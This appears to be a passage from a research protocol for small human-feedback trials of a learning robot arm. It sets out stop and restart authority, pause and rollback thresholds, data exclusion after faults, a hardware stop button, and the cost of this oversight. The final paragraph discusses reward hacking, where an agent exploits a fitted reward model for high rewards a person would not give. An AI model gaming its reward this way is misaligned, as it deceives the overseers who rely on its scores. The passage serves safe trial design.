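| Fallback | A slow, fixed handover that doesn't use anything learned | Established |
| Who may halt | The participant, the named operator or the named independent monitor, each acting alone | Right to leave and independent monitoring established; details inferred |
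| Who may restart | The lead researcher and the monitor together | Inferred |
| End the trial | Any injury, or any failure of the stop button or the limits | Written stopping rules established; this list inferred |
| Pause the trial | The second session with a lesser fault, such as a spilled cup | Inferred |
| Return to an earlier version | At least ten fewer successes than the starting version in 100 test handovers | Inferred |

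The starting values limit each participant's influence most at the beginning. After the first three participants, each has a sixth of the weight, so one person who switches from −1 to +1 moves the average by 0.33, compared with 0.67 without the starting values. After all 12, the same switch moves it by 0.13 with the starting values and 0.17 without them. The drawback is that honest feedback also gets only half the weight in the first update. If only one participant has rated a situation, that person still has a quarter of the weight there, so the monitor should see a list of such situations before each update.

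Some researchers will want the agent to learn during the session because they are studying live training. Each participant could then train a separate copy of the same saved version, within the same limits. The researchers would review the data from the copies before combining it.

Pausing the trial at the second lesser fault is a compromise between false alarms and missed faults. If 5 per cent of sessions have a lesser fault, the trial has a 12 per cent chance of pausing needlessly. If 30 per cent do, the chance of a pause is 91 per cent. Waiting for a third fault would lower the chance of a needless pause to 2 per cent, but it would also lower the chance of catching the worse agent to 75 per cent. A pause delays the trial by a day or two, so pausing at the second fault seems better. The operator can check the count after every session without adding to the false alarms, because the count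 never goes down.

The test handovers use a stand in place of a person. If the old and new versions both succeed 90 per cent of the time, the new one will score at least ten points lower only about 1 per cent of the time. If the new version's true success rate has fallen to 75 per cent, the test will detect the drop about 85 per cent of the time. Testing with a stand can't show whether a handover would make a person flinch or feel rushed, so the independent monitor should also watch recordings of real sessions.

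If researchers go back to an earlier version but leave in the data that caused the fault, the agent would relearn the fault at the next update. They should set those data aside, as the third Oralytics fallback did with malformed data, and keep them for the final analysis. They should do the same with any stretch of a session that ends in a halt. The agent then doesn't learn to avoid halts, but it doesn't learn what was wrong either, so the operator may have to tighten the controller's limits before the next session.

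Participants should be able to stop the arm without explaining why, just as Cobot's users could silence it. The stop button must cut the motor's power directly, because a stop command sent through the learning software fails when that software crashes.

After the last session, the researchers freeze the agent and tell participants about any fault that affected them. They then report every version, halt and exclusion, including those that turned out not to matter.

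### Whether a small trial can afford it

Many small trials are run by one student with a few weeks, and this protocol adds a lot of work. Twelve one-hour sessions take 12 person-hours with one researcher and 24 with an operator and an observer. If each of the four updates needs two people for half a day, that adds about 32 more. The total, about 56 person-hours, is more than four times the original 12, not counting the time needed to write code for the checks.

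The two health trials suggest that skipping the preparation saves less time than the preparation would take. The Oralytics team used broad checks because it was in a hurry, and its engineers then spent longer tracing each fault. The MiWaves team put in more effort beforehand and solved its problems faster. However, both trials had software teams, and Trella and colleagues don't report the hours, so the comparison can't show whether preparation would save a single student time overall.

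In a small trial, people can also do checks that would need software in a large one. With three participants a week, someone can read the complete log every evening. The amount of oversight should depend on how much the agent could harm a person rather than on the number of participants. A trial of an agent that plays Tetris needs consent, saved versions of the agent and a measure of the goal, but has little need for an independent monitor. A trial of a chatbot that advises people in distress needs one even with only five participants, and a team that can't find a monitor should test the chatbot on simulated users instead.

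A more serious objection is that a trial with only four updates may end before any hacking appears, a risk already seen with the mountain-car agents. The researchers can look for later failures by continuing to train the agent on the fitted reward model after the participants have gone home. No one can get hurt at that stage, but the model will keep producing high rewards where a real person might have stopped giving praise.
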